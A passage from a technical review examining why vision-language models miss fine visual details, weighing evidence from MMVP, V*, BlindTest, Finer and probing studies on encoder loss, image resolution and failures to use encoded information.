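where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If Z reveals nothing about which way the dog faces, even a perfect language model can only guess.

### CLIP-blind pairs and the MMVP benchmark

The best-known evidence for the argument comes from Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*. They searched two large image collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, for pairs of images that look clearly different but have nearly the same CLIP vector. To find the visual differences automatically, they used DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. They selected pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs.

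They then went through the image pairs by hand, looked for a difference that CLIP seemed to miss, and wrote simple questions about it, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" These questions make up MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), a benchmark of 150 pairs and 300 questions, each with two possible answers. The model answers each question separately and gets credit for a pair only if both answers are right, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. A model that gives the same answer for both images gets no credit when the right answers differ, which is how the original LLaVA could score 5.5 per cent, far below chance.

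GPT-4V got 38.7 per cent of the pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7 per cent. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP both scored below chance. Four volunteers answered 95.7 per cent of the individual questions correctly, so they got at least 91 per cent of the pairs right, even if no two of their mistakes fell in the same pair.

Tong and colleagues also checked whether the wording caused the errors. GPT-4V scored 40.3 per cent when they swapped the two options and 37.3 per cent when they labelled them with numbers instead of letters. They concluded that the fault lies in the encoder and not in the language model or in how the two are joined, but this doesn't follow from the check. It shows that GPT-4V's errors don't depend on the format of the options, but a language model that received the detail and failed to use it would produce the same result.

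### Nine patterns that CLIP gets wrong

To see what the questions had in common, Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to group them. It found nine visual patterns:

- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition, such as whether a flag is blowing in the wind
- quantity and count
- position and relation to other objects
- colour and appearance
- structural and physical characteristics
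- text
- viewpoint and perspective

They next tested CLIP without a language model attached. For each pattern they assembled 15 pairs of images with captions, and CLIP had to match both captions in a pair to the right images. The 336-pixel CLIP encoder used in LLaVA-1.5 matched 20 per cent of all pairs correctly and none of the 15 orientation pairs. Larger models of the same type did better, but the best reached only 39.3 per cent, and a model with five billion parameters reached 33.3 per cent. More data and larger networks clearly helped with only two patterns, colour and state.

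Other work has found similar weaknesses. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) shows that the more objects an image contains, the further its CLIP vector lies from the label of any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, the labels are about as close to random noise as to the image's vector. In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026), most errors in searches for coloured shapes came from confusing a few similar-looking pairs, especially pentagons and hexagons.

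Tong and colleagues compared CLIP's score on each pattern with the scores of multimodal models. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP. They took this as a sign that CLIP's weaknesses pass to the models built on it. With only nine patterns, though, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. Google's closed models Bard and Gemini had similar correlations, 0.79 and 0.72, and outsiders don't know whether either used CLIP. They may have, or the patterns that are hard for CLIP may be hard for most vision systems.

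### Adding a second encoder

If CLIP drops details that DINOv2 keeps, giving the language model both sets of features should help. Tong and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, they added the two encoders' features together in various proportions before the connector. In the second, they gave each encoder its own connector and interleaved the resulting visual tokens so that tokens from the same place in the image stayed together.

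| Model | Visual features | MMVP pairs correct | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| LLaVA | 25% CLIP and 75% DINOv2, added | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| LLaVA | DINOv2 | 13.4% | 68.5 |
| LLaVA | CLIP and DINOv2, interleaved | 16.7% | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP | 24.7% | 84.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP and DINOv2, interleaved, 336 pixels | 31.3% | 81.8 |

Adding features improved the original LLaVA's answers about images but made it worse at following instructions. Interleaving the features avoided this trade-off but doubled the number of visual tokens. The gain was much smaller for LLaVA-1.5, and its accuracy at reading text in images fell from 61.3 to 58.7 per cent.

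MMVP also favours DINOv2, because Tong and colleagues chose pairs that are far apart in DINOv2's space. They didn't look for pairs that CLIP separates and DINOv2 confuses. This selection probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since MAE, another encoder trained only on images, wasn't used to choose the pairs and still raised LLaVA-1.5's score to 27.3 per cent, compared with 28.0 for DINOv2 in the same set-up.

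The number of remaining errors is a bigger problem for the argument. In LLaVA-1.5, the best mixture raised the number of correct pairs from 37 to 47 out of 150. The model still failed 103 pairs, even though DINOv2 gives the two images in every pair quite different vectors. DINOv2 may separate some of these pairs by something other than the detail in the question, such as the background, but it is unlikely to do so for most of them. The language model therefore probably failed to use some details it received.

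### How later models score on MMVP

Scores on MMVP have risen considerably. *AMVICC* (Basappa, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on the benchmark. Llama 3.2 90B got 84.2 per cent of the pairs right, GPT-4o 71.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.4, Claude Opus 4.1 69.3 and Grok 4 39.7. These scores are averages over nine categories of unequal size, some of them very small. The viewpoint category, for example, has only nine pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4 got one of them right.

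Oddly, Llama 3.2 beat both newer Llama 4 models in the test. The questions have been public since 2024, so some models may have trained on them. Still, the order of difficulty looks familiar. The 11 models averaged 80 per cent on the presence of features and 75 per cent on colour, but only 52 per cent on position and 56 per cent on counting.

The rise shows that multimodal models can learn to answer these questions, but not what was wrong before, because the newer models differ from LLaVA-1.5 in their encoders, language models and training data all at once. The steps of the argument need to be tested separately.

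### Whether CLIP has a reason to keep detail

As a description of CLIP's summary vector, the one it compares with captions, the first step holds up well. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, show that the distances between image vectors follow from how well the images match captions. Suppose the vectors have d numbers each. Put the vectors of d suitable captions in the rows of a matrix T and the image vectors in the rows of a matrix X. The table of similarities between captions and images is then

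$$S = T X^{\top}, \quad \text{so} \quad X^{\top} = T^{-1} S$$

The images' similarities to captions determine the image vectors and the distances between them. Two images therefore end up close together when captions do little to distinguish them, as the argument predicts for a dog facing left and a dog facing right.

The loss shapes the patch vectors only indirectly, so a patch vector can keep a detail that no caption mentions without increasing the loss. Even if training does little to preserve such details, it doesn't necessarily remove them. Each layer of the encoder adds to its input instead of replacing it, so some unneeded detail may survive.

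The first step also describes newer encoders less well. According to *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026), SigLIP 2, a widely used successor to CLIP, combines the contrastive objective with captioning, self-distillation and filling in hidden parts of the image. *LLaVA-UHD v4* still holds that encoders of this family "capture only what alt-text describes" (alt-text is the short description attached to an image on a web page). The Qwen Team went further and trained Qwen3-VL's encoder together with the language model.

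### Summary vectors and patch vectors

The second step, that CLIP's output lacks the detail, is the weakest. For one thing, a cosine similarity of 0.95 leaves more room than it seems to. Two vectors u and v of length 1 with that similarity are

$$\lVert u - v \rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

apart, so their similarities to the same caption can differ by up to 0.32. One image could match a caption at 0.3 and the other at 0.1, the same gap as between right and wrong matches in the earlier example of the owl and the bus.

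Raw distances also understate what the vectors contain. Herzog and Wang took an easy set of cat and dog photographs and used one image to retrieve others of the same species. CLIP scored 87.1 and DINOv2 81.8, but DINOv2's lower score doesn't mean it can't distinguish cats from dogs. With 16 labelled examples of each species, a classifier on CLIP's unchanged vectors was right 99.7 per cent of the time. CLIP's vectors contained the distinction, but the overall distances between them also reflected everything else in the pictures.

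Above all, LLaVA uses the 576 patch vectors, not the summary vector that Tong and colleagues compared. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) tested how much this matters by comparing CLIP with multimodal models that keep the same encoder frozen. The test used pairs of images that differ, for example, in whether a mug is to the left or right of a plate. CLIP matched both captions correctly in 1.9 per cent of the left-right pairs, and LLaVA-1.5 did so in 93.2 per cent.

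CLIP's accuracy on single images was 49.0 per cent. In about 94 per cent of the pairs, it preferred the same caption for both images and so got exactly one right. Judged by its summary vector, CLIP barely distinguishes left from right, although its patch vectors contain this information.

Li, Koh and Du confirmed this by retraining LLaVA-1.5 so that its language model received only the summary vector. This version got 8.7 per cent of pairs correct, compared with 68.9 per cent for a version they trained the same way on the patch vectors.

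They also converted LLaVA-1.5 into a CLIP-like model that reduces each image to one vector. It matched 95.1 per cent of the left-right pairs when the prompt included a question about position, and none when it didn't. So even a single vector can carry left and right if the question indicates that this detail should be kept, but CLIP produces its vector without the question.

### Whether the encoder explains the errors

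The third step is true but applies only to details that are missing from all the patch vectors. A language model may also be able to do some of the processing that the encoder did not. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) disabled parts of self-attention, the mechanism by which tokens exchange information, in three CLIP-based models. When the visual features carried less information about their surroundings, the language model largely compensated for the loss.

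Models with the same encoder can have very different scores, but their scores should be similar if lost detail explained most errors. Li, Koh and Du rewrote MMVP as a matching task and tested three multimodal models with the same frozen CLIP encoder. Phi-3-V got 30.7 per cent of the pairs right, LLaVA-1.5 got 36.0 and LLaMA-3-V got 50.0, while CLIP on its own got 14.0. The encoder was therefore not the limit for Phi-3-V or LLaVA-1.5 on many of the pairs they failed. These results don't show whether it was the limit for LLaMA-3-V on the half it failed.

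Li, Koh and Du also tried a method of generating answers that gives more weight to the image. It improved LLaVA-1.5 by about 6 per cent without a new encoder, roughly as much as mixing in DINOv2 had.

A better encoder still helps. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) replaced the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 with a version trained further on edited images and long captions, kept the rest of the training recipe, and reports a clear improvement on MMVP. This is good evidence that the encoder affects the errors, but weaker evidence that the original encoder had lost the detail, because the new one might only have made the detail easier for the language model to use.

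### Probes of 14 encoders

Probes can test for the detail directly. In 2026 researchers rendered objects, each made of 10 to 15 coloured cubes, from two opposite sides and asked models questions about them. People outperformed models most at counting the cubes of each colour. People got every count right for 93.3 per cent of the objects, and the best of 16 models did so for 7.2 per cent.

The group then trained probes on the outputs of 14 frozen encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and ten encoders taken from the models in the test. For each view, the probe received the average of all the patch vectors. The probes recovered some facts easily. Probes on CLIP and DINOv2 both scored 0.97 on whether an object has a column above a certain height, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But probes for whether an object's outline is symmetrical did little or no better than probes trained on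 shuffled answers, and no probe recovered the full set of colour counts for more than 3.5 per cent of objects.

DINOv2, which was trained without captions, had no general advantage over CLIP on these images. Its probe was better than CLIP's at estimating the total number of cubes but worse at identifying the most common colours (0.61 against 0.76).

Encoders may still hold the detail despite the failure on colour counts. The researchers warn that a weak result shows only what a probe on averaged features can recover, not whether the information is there. Averaging blurs the patches together, and each probe learned from only about 80 objects.

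They tested this on colour counts with 800 training objects and a probe that could weight patches differently. This probe recovered every count for 61.7 per cent of the objects from the encoder of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, and for 65.0 per cent from the connector's output, which is what the language model receives. Qwen3.5-27B itself had answered correctly for 3.0 per cent. Training the language model with the encoder and connector frozen raised Qwen3.5-27B's score to 68.6 per cent.

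For this task and this model, the encoder had not lost the detail. *Response Wide Shut?* and *Encoded but Unused* also distinguish between missing and unused information. The group ran the larger probe on only two encoders, those of Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma4-31B, and only for colour counts. The results therefore do not show whether CLIP's patch vectors contain the counts, or whether any of the 14 encoders keeps enough information to judge symmetry.

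## The view that the model gets too few pixels and tokens

Some researchers think the encoders are good enough and blame the shrinking of images before encoding. A model can handle only a limited number of visual tokens per image, so software shrinks large photographs to fit, and no encoder can restore the detail this removes from small objects.

If most errors occur because the model gets too few pixels and tokens, models should do worse on smaller objects, improve when those objects are enlarged, and rarely make mistakes on large, plain shapes.

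### Searching a large photograph

The best-known early work on the problem is by Wu and Xie (2023), who built a search method called V* and a benchmark to go with it. The benchmark has 191 questions about photographs that average 2,246 by 1,582 pixels. Of the questions, 115 are about an attribute of an object, such as its colour or material, and 76 are about the relative position of two objects. People answered 99.0 per cent correctly, and guessing would score 36.0 per cent. InstructBLIP scored 34.0 per cent, LLaVA-1.5 48.7 and GPT-4V 55.0.

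Wu and Xie's own system starts from a 224-pixel view of the photograph. Its language model first decides whether that view is enough to answer the question, and if not, lists the objects it needs to see. To teach it this, they wrote 100,000 training questions about objects that were absent or smaller than 20 by 20 pixels. The right response was to name the missing objects instead of guessing. The system then looks for each listed object:

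1. A search model tries to locate the object in the whole image. If its confidence is high, the search ends.
2. Otherwise the search model produces a heatmap of promising regions. If the heatmap is too faint, the system asks where such an object would probably be, and makes a heatmap of that place instead.
3. The system cuts the image into four pieces (two if it is long and thin) and repeats the process on the most promising piece first, until it finds the object or the pieces become too small.

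The language model then receives a crop of each object along with its coordinates. This system scored 75.4 per cent, compared with 45.0 per cent for the same model trained on the same data without the search. Replacing the guided search with standard object detectors lowered the score to about 62 to 63 per cent.

The search took six seconds per object on one A100 graphics processor but added few tokens to the model's input for the final answer. When the search found one object, the language model received 256 tokens for the crop and 32 for a compressed view of the whole photograph, 32 more than for a plain 224-pixel image.

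Newer models do far better on these questions. *Perceive-to-Reason*, a 2026 paper mainly about training a model to look before it reasons, lists scores of 66.0 per cent for GPT-4o, 86.9 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 95.7 for OpenAI's o3.

### Whether size itself causes the errors

Questions about small objects in large photographs could be hard for reasons other than the objects' size, so low scores on them don't prove that size is the problem. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, tested the effect of size with TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. They sorted 4,370 questions by the share of the image taken up by the answer's text. "Small" meant less than 0.5 per cent and "large" meant at least 5 per cent.

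They then gave each model a second image along with the original, a square crop around the text, enlarged to the model's full input size:

| Model | Small text | Small text with crop | Large text | Large text with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 21.8% | 69.6% | 45.3% | 53.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4% | 70.0% | 50.7% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 75.6% | 69.2% | 71.7% |

All three models did worse on small text than on large text without the crop, but better on small text with it. The small-text questions were therefore not harder in themselves, which is strong evidence that small text size causes errors.

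Cropping enlarges the target, but it also shows the model where to look and removes the surroundings. In *LOCUS*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the target at its original size and blacked out the rest of each photograph in the V* benchmark. Accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL rose from 79.6 to 85.9 per cent. Part of the benefit of zooming must therefore come from something other than magnification. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) split a zoom into its parts to measure the effect of each.

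Zhang and colleagues also examined whether models fail to find small text or find it and fail to read it. They measured the attention from the first token of the answer to each part of the image, and divided this by the same measurement for a prompt that asks only for a general description. In most layers, this relative attention was higher in the box containing the answer than in an average box of the same size. The difference was about as large when the model answered incorrectly as when it answered correctly, so the usual problem on these photographs was reading the text.

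Their cropping method, ViCrop, uses this attention map and needs no training. It slides windows of several sizes over the map and finds the position with the most attention for each size. Of these, it picks the window whose total attention differs most from the totals at neighbouring positions, enlarges that part of the image and adds its tokens to the original ones. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA rose from 47.8 to 55.2 per cent. Crops based on the known position of the text gave about 64 per cent across the three size groups, so the automatic crops achieved a little under half of that gain. Questions about counting and about relations between objects benefited least, since ViCrop enlarges only one region.

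On the V* benchmark, ViCrop raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 42.4 to 62.3 per cent when Zhang and colleagues first divided each photograph into blocks of under 1,024 pixels and made a separate attention map for each block. When they made one map of the whole shrunken photograph, accuracy reached only 47.6 per cent, probably because shrinking can make an object too small for the model to find as well as to identify.

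### How small is too small

Zhang and colleagues measured size as a share of the image, while *The Last Visible Pixel* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) measures it in pixels. Its benchmark, FineSightBench, places patterns between 4 and 48 pixels across on a 448-pixel canvas. In the perception tasks, a model names a letter, shape or object. In the reasoning tasks, it counts small targets, puts them in order or works out their positions.

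Performance on the perception tasks levelled off at about 12 pixels. Performance on the reasoning tasks stayed limited even at larger sizes, with persistent errors in counting and in the order of items. More pixels would fix the perception errors but probably not the reasoning errors.

A 12-pixel pattern is smaller than one patch in many current models. Li and colleagues give patch sizes of 16 pixels for Gemma 4 and 14 for Llama 4 Scout. In Qwen3-VL, one visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a 12-pixel letter fills at most 14 per cent of that area. If models can read letters of that size, an object does not need several tokens to itself, and the number of pixels matters more than the number of tokens. But the threshold is approximate, because developers of closed models don't disclose how they resize images internally.

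The 12-pixel figure fits the TextVQA results. At LLaVA-1.5's input size, 0.5 per cent of the image is 564 pixels, the area of a word 47 pixels long and 12 high. Most words in the small group would be smaller. The figure may also explain why newer models do better, since the 30-pixel object in the earlier example of a 2,240-pixel photograph falls below 12 pixels in LLaVA-1.5 but not in GPT-4o or GPT-6 Astra.

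### What each remedy costs

The obvious remedy is a larger input. Multiplying the image's width and height by α multiplies the number of patches by α² and the number of comparisons between patches by α⁴. Enlarging LLaVA-1.5's input from 336 to 896 pixels per side, enough to make the 30-pixel object 12 pixels wide, would take about seven times as many tokens and 51 times as many comparisons.

The other remedies spend tokens differently. For the same photograph, 2,240 by 1,680 pixels, the arithmetic is as follows:

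| Remedy | Width of the object at the encoder | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5) | 4.5 pixels | 576 |
| Larger fixed input, 896 pixels | 12 pixels | 4,096 |
| Nine 336-pixel tiles and a small overview | 13.5 pixels | 5,760 |
| Variable resolution, as in Qwen3-VL | 30 pixels | about 3,700 |
| One 560-pixel crop added to the original | 18 pixels | 1,152 |
| Three nested crops added to the original | up to 30 pixels | 2,304 |
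| Training on answers from zoomed-in images | unchanged | unchanged |

**Variable resolution and tiling.** *Not All Error Yields to Scale* compares variable resolution with tiling, where the encoder takes a large image one square at a time, in 26 open models and with images from 224 pixels to 8K. It fits the error rate L with the formula

$$L(N, R) = e_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{R^{\beta}}$$

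where N is the size of the language model, R is the number of visual tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results (this α is unrelated to the one above). If β were 0.5, for example, four times as many tokens would halve the last term and leave the rest alone. The constant e<sub>∞</sub> is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited tokens.

The number of visual tokens grew substantially with image size in the Qwen models but changed little in InternVL, a family that uses tiling, so a larger image gives InternVL's language model little extra visual input. On a fixed computing budget, the formula favours more visual tokens for Qwen and a larger language model for InternVL.

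For most kinds of scene, the fitted error floor for reading text was close to zero, so more tokens and a larger model can remove nearly all of those errors. The floor for reasoning about aerial and satellite scenes was 78 per cent. Overall, in 31 per cent of cases (a case is one question put to one series of models), average accuracy across all the sizes was below 20 per cent. In these cases, going from the lowest to the highest quarter of compute raised the probability of a right answer by only 1.4 percentage points. Faulty answer keys could explain some of these failures, but surely not in nearly a third of all cases.

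Some models can call a cropping tool to zoom in on part of a photograph while they work on an answer. The model specifies a region, and the software cuts it from the original photograph and encodes it as new tokens, which are added to the sequence. The model can then answer or zoom again. Zooming uses far fewer tokens than enlarging the whole photograph, but each zoom adds tokens and another round of computation.

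In *Zooming without Zooming*, Wei, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much a perfect zoom would help. Their benchmark, ZoomBench, has 845 questions about small details, each with the full image and a crop of the relevant region. GPT-5.1 scored 47.2 per cent on the full images and 70.1 on the crops, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 59.3 and 78.3. The average over eight models rose from 50.0 to 71.1, so the crops removed about two fifths of the errors. Counting remained the hardest category, at 55.9 per cent with the crop.

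These figures may overstate the benefit of zooming a little, because a model wrote the questions and proposed the answers while looking only at the crops. People then checked them against both views.

A crop can also lose context that the question needs. Given a tight crop of one parking space, a model called it a lane. Jung and colleagues therefore added three nested crops of the same place, each wider than the last. LLaVA-1.5 scored 59.1 per cent on TextVQA with these crops, compared with 54.1 with ViCrop's single crop. It scored 53.5 with ViCrop's three best crops, which take as many tokens as the nested ones, so the extra tokens helped only when they showed how the detail fitted into its surroundings.

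Wei and colleagues also tried to train a model to get the benefit of zooming without having to zoom when it answers. They cropped small regions, each under about a tenth of the image, and had strong models write questions about the crops. They put several answers to each question to a vote and kept only the questions with high agreement. They then paired these questions with the full images and drew a box around each cropped region, so that "the sign" could mean only one sign. They trained a smaller model on 74,000 of these examples using reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers. At test time, the model received the full image with no box or crop.

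The table compares versions of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on four benchmarks of fine detail, including the V* one:

| Version | V* benchmark | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| With a zoom tool | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Trained on zoomed-in answers, no tool | 91.1% | 81.9% |

The trained model was also about ten times as fast as models that zoom. It gets the same pixels and tokens as the original model, so its 5.4-point gain cannot come from more of either. The original model must therefore have already received some of the details it got wrong on these benchmarks.

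On ZoomBench, training raised the score by 20.2 points on full images and by 10.3 points on crops, so part of the improvement is unrelated to finding small regions. ZoomBench is also a favourable test for this method because the same procedure produced both the benchmark's questions and the training examples.

Tao and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler training task. They gave the model a crop and the full image, and rewarded it for marking where the crop came from. This raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on the V* benchmark from 79.6 to 87.4 per cent, again with no extra tokens at test time.

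### The objection from large, plain shapes

A shortage of pixels cannot easily explain mistakes about shapes that fill much of the image. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, collected such mistakes in BlindTest, a set of seven tasks:

- count how often two lines cross
- tell whether two circles touch or overlap
- name the circled letter in a word
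- count overlapping circles or pentagons
- count squares nested inside one another
- count the rows and columns of a grid
- count the single-colour routes between two stations on a simple map

Four leading models of 2024 averaged 58.07 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 77.8 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 50.2 per cent. Using images up to three times as wide made little difference on the line-crossing task.

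Defenders of the pixel view can reply that the details that matter are small even though the shapes are large. In the smallest images, two circles 55 pixels wide may be less than 3 pixels apart. Most models did much better when the shapes were farther apart, which fits this reply because a wider gap covers more pixels. But GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes even when the gap was as wide as a circle's radius, at least 27 pixels. The four models also averaged only 47 per cent accuracy when counting the rows and columns of grids whose cells were at least about 50 pixels wide.

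Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the encoders of two small open models, and the probes answered the two-circle and line-crossing questions with at least 99.47 per cent accuracy. For these two tasks, then, the images contained enough pixels and the encoders had kept the information needed to answer. The size of the language model also matters. In the paper's supplement, they report that the open model LLaVA-OneVision scored 18.8 per cent with half a billion parameters and 45.9 per cent with 72 billion.

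A lack of visual detail should also produce scattered errors. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four commercial models on eye charts whose symbols face up, down, left or right. The errors instead tended towards one direction, such as right for Gemini and down for Claude, which looks more like a bias in the answer than a lack of detail. In its fast mode, Gemini read 43.0 per cent of the symbols correctly, but its answers were 96 per cent consistent when it was asked again. On a chart where every symbol faced up, GPT was nearly perfect, while the fast modes of Claude and Gemini got essentially none right.

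Some 2026 models have almost solved BlindTest. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-27B reports a score of 96.9 per cent, compared with 85.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 79.5 for the largest Qwen3-VL, both from 2025. The tasks have been public since 2024 and a program can generate endless similar images, so Qwen3.5-27B may have been trained on such images. The skill doesn't seem to carry over to other simple pictures. The model's BabyVision score on the same card is at most 44.6 per cent, and without extra training it nearly always miscounted the coloured cubes.

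Counting is still the clearest case where more pixels are not enough. According to *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash can count up to about 150 plain dots exactly, yet even the strongest models tested were right only about 20 per cent of the time on photographs with 61 to 80 objects. Objects in photographs overlap and vary in size, so some may well be too small to make out. But Su and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra their images at the original resolution, so shrinking the images is unlikely to explain its low score on their counting questions.

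## The view that the detail is encoded but not used

The cube-counting results for Qwen3.5-27B show that a language model can receive a detail and still answer wrongly. Because of results like these, some researchers attribute failures on fine detail mainly to what happens after encoding.

This view has two versions. One is that the model fails at cross-modal linking, so it encodes a bird's features but doesn't connect them with its stored information about birds. The other is that the language prior outweighs the image, so a model shown a five-legged dog answers "four" when asked how many legs it has, because dogs normally have four.

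### From "bird" to the species

The best-known evidence for a linking failure is Finer, a benchmark that Kim and Ji built from six existing collections. Two cover birds (CUB-200-2011 and NABirds), one each covers dogs, cars and aircraft, and iNaturalist covers 10,000 species. Models had to name the object at three levels, starting with the broadest, and the prompt included the category from the level above. An answer counted as correct if the right label appeared in its first 20 tokens.

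These are the results on iNaturalist. The last column comes from a special prompt, explained below.

| Model | Broad class | Middle level | Fine category | Fine category, attributes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 96.9% | 40.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| InstructBLIP (13B) | 98.4% | 50.2% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4V | 100% | 83.1% | 18.8% | 53.1% |

The size of the drop is partly due to the format. The prompt listed 11 options for the broad class, but for the species the model had to produce one name out of 10,000 without a list.

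Kim and Ji argue that the models encode knowledge about the species but can't retrieve it when given a photograph. LLaVA-1.5 did better with written attributes than with photographs, but this is weak evidence for their view, because the attributes, which came from Wikipedia, may have included details that the photographs lacked. Kim and Ji acknowledge that legs or wings may be hidden in a given picture.

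They also asked models to list the distinguishing features of a species, and compared the lists with Wikipedia. The lists were closer to Wikipedia when the models worked from text than from an image. But the text prompt gave the exact name of the species, while the image prompt gave only the middle-level category, such as "dragonfly". A model given the image had to identify the species before it could recall its features, so the difference could come from poor linking or poor recognition.

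The prompt in the last column, AttrSeek, provides better evidence. It asks the model to list the most distinctive physical attributes it can make out in the image, then returns that list with the request for a name. GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 18.8 to 53.1 per cent, although the list could add no visual information beyond what the model had already extracted. Putting the attributes into words apparently let GPT-4V connect them with a name. Extra reasoning alone helped much less. An ordinary prompt to think step by step raised accuracy to 20.3 per cent, or 24.4 with three worked examples.

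These scores may come from a small number of images. Many of the percentages are whole multiples of 1/64, which would fit a sample of 64. If so, GPT-4V went from 12 correct answers to 34. That change is too large to be luck, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the higher score would run from about 41 to 65 per cent.

AttrSeek did not help LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP, so there is no such evidence of a linking failure in the open models. Training helped LLaVA-1.5 somewhat. Kim and Ji trained the 7-billion-parameter version on five of the six collections and tested it on the sixth. On dogs, it scored 16.7 per cent before training, 22.9 after training to name the breed directly, and 36.3 after training to list attributes first. On iNaturalist, the corresponding scores were 6.8, 7.1 and 7.5 per cent.

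### How much the connector loses

Kim and Ji also blame the connector, because their probes did worse after LLaVA-1.5's projector than before it. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*. Their benchmark, FG-BMK, appeared at ICLR 2026 and has 1.01 million questions about 280,000 images.

Yu and colleagues trained classifiers on LLaVA's visual features before and after the connector. On the 200 bird species of CUB-200-2011, accuracy fell from 79.8 per cent before the connector to 73.2 per cent after it. The average loss over five collections was 3.4 points. They suspected that the connector had learned from overly general captions, such as "bird" for a particular albatross. When they retrained it with captions that named the fine category, accuracy on the birds rose to 75.1 per cent.

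The connector loses some detail, but far too little to explain the errors. A classifier applied to the connector's output still named the right bird for 73.2 per cent of the photographs, whereas the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 5.3 per cent on the same collection in Kim and Ji's test. The comparison is uneven because the classifier learned from labelled examples and had only 200 names to choose from, but the visual tokens clearly contain enough detail to distinguish most of these species.

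Some of the 3.4-point drop after LLaVA-1.5's projector may reflect information that has become harder for a classifier to learn from, rather than information that was lost. The projector lengthens each vector, so it has room to keep everything.

FG-BMK also avoids the problem with open-ended species questions by giving the model a name to confirm or a set of names to choose from. The wrong names come from closely related categories. InternVL3, an open model from 2025, answered 99.8 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly when it had to tell birds from insects or other classes. It scored 90.8 per cent when choosing between genera, such as albatross and gull, and 61.2 per cent when choosing between species of the same genus. On true-or-false questions about species, where guessing would score 50 per cent, it scored 62.5 per cent. So the model has trouble telling similar species apart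 even when it doesn't have to come up with the name.

InternVL3 also did badly on some of the attributes that tell birds apart. It chose the right eye colour for 84.6 per cent of the birds, but the right wing colour for only 30.2 per cent and the right tail shape for 10.4 per cent. If a model can't report a tail's shape, it probably can't use that shape to name the species. If its only problem were linking features it recognised to a stored species name, these scores would all be high. But the attribute questions also require the model to link a visible shape to a term such as "forked", so the low scores don't prove that it missed the shape itself.

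Missing knowledge also plays a part. LLaVA's accuracy on true-or-false questions ranged from about 30 per cent for some bird species to nearly 90 per cent for others. After Yu and colleagues fine-tuned it on equal numbers of examples of each species, its accuracy was high for all of them. The visual features had evidently been good enough, but the model had not learned which names went with them.

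Even fine-tuned models are less accurate than a simple classifier that uses their own visual features. On the birds, the models gave the right short answer for 85.6 per cent of the images, compared with 91.7 per cent for the classifier. On aircraft, the figures were 66.2 and 78.9 per cent. Specialized aircraft classifiers reach 95.4 per cent, so for aircraft the visual features are also weaker than they could be.

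Other researchers have studied linking using facts about things instead of their names. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues found that models recalled about half as many facts about something when they had to rely on an image of it as when the text named it. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues offer an explanation in *Too Late to Recall*. The model must identify what the image shows before it can look up facts about it, and both steps happen as the tokens pass through the layers. If the first step finishes too late, the tokens have already passed the layers that would have looked up the facts.

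### Reading answers straight from the encoder

Naming a species takes knowledge as well as sight, so *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) uses six tasks that require almost no knowledge. In one, a dot marks a point in a photograph, and the model must decide which of four dots in a second photograph marks the corresponding point. Fu and colleagues also answered the same questions directly from the encoder, by picking the dot whose patch vector was most similar to the first dot's.

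They did this with four frozen encoders, each joined to Vicuna. The table shows the results for CLIP, and its final column shows the results for the same model given a blank image.

| Task | Directly from CLIP | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Match points in two views of a scene | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Match parts with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
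| Pick the nearer of two objects | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Match pictures by art style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Find the odd object out | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

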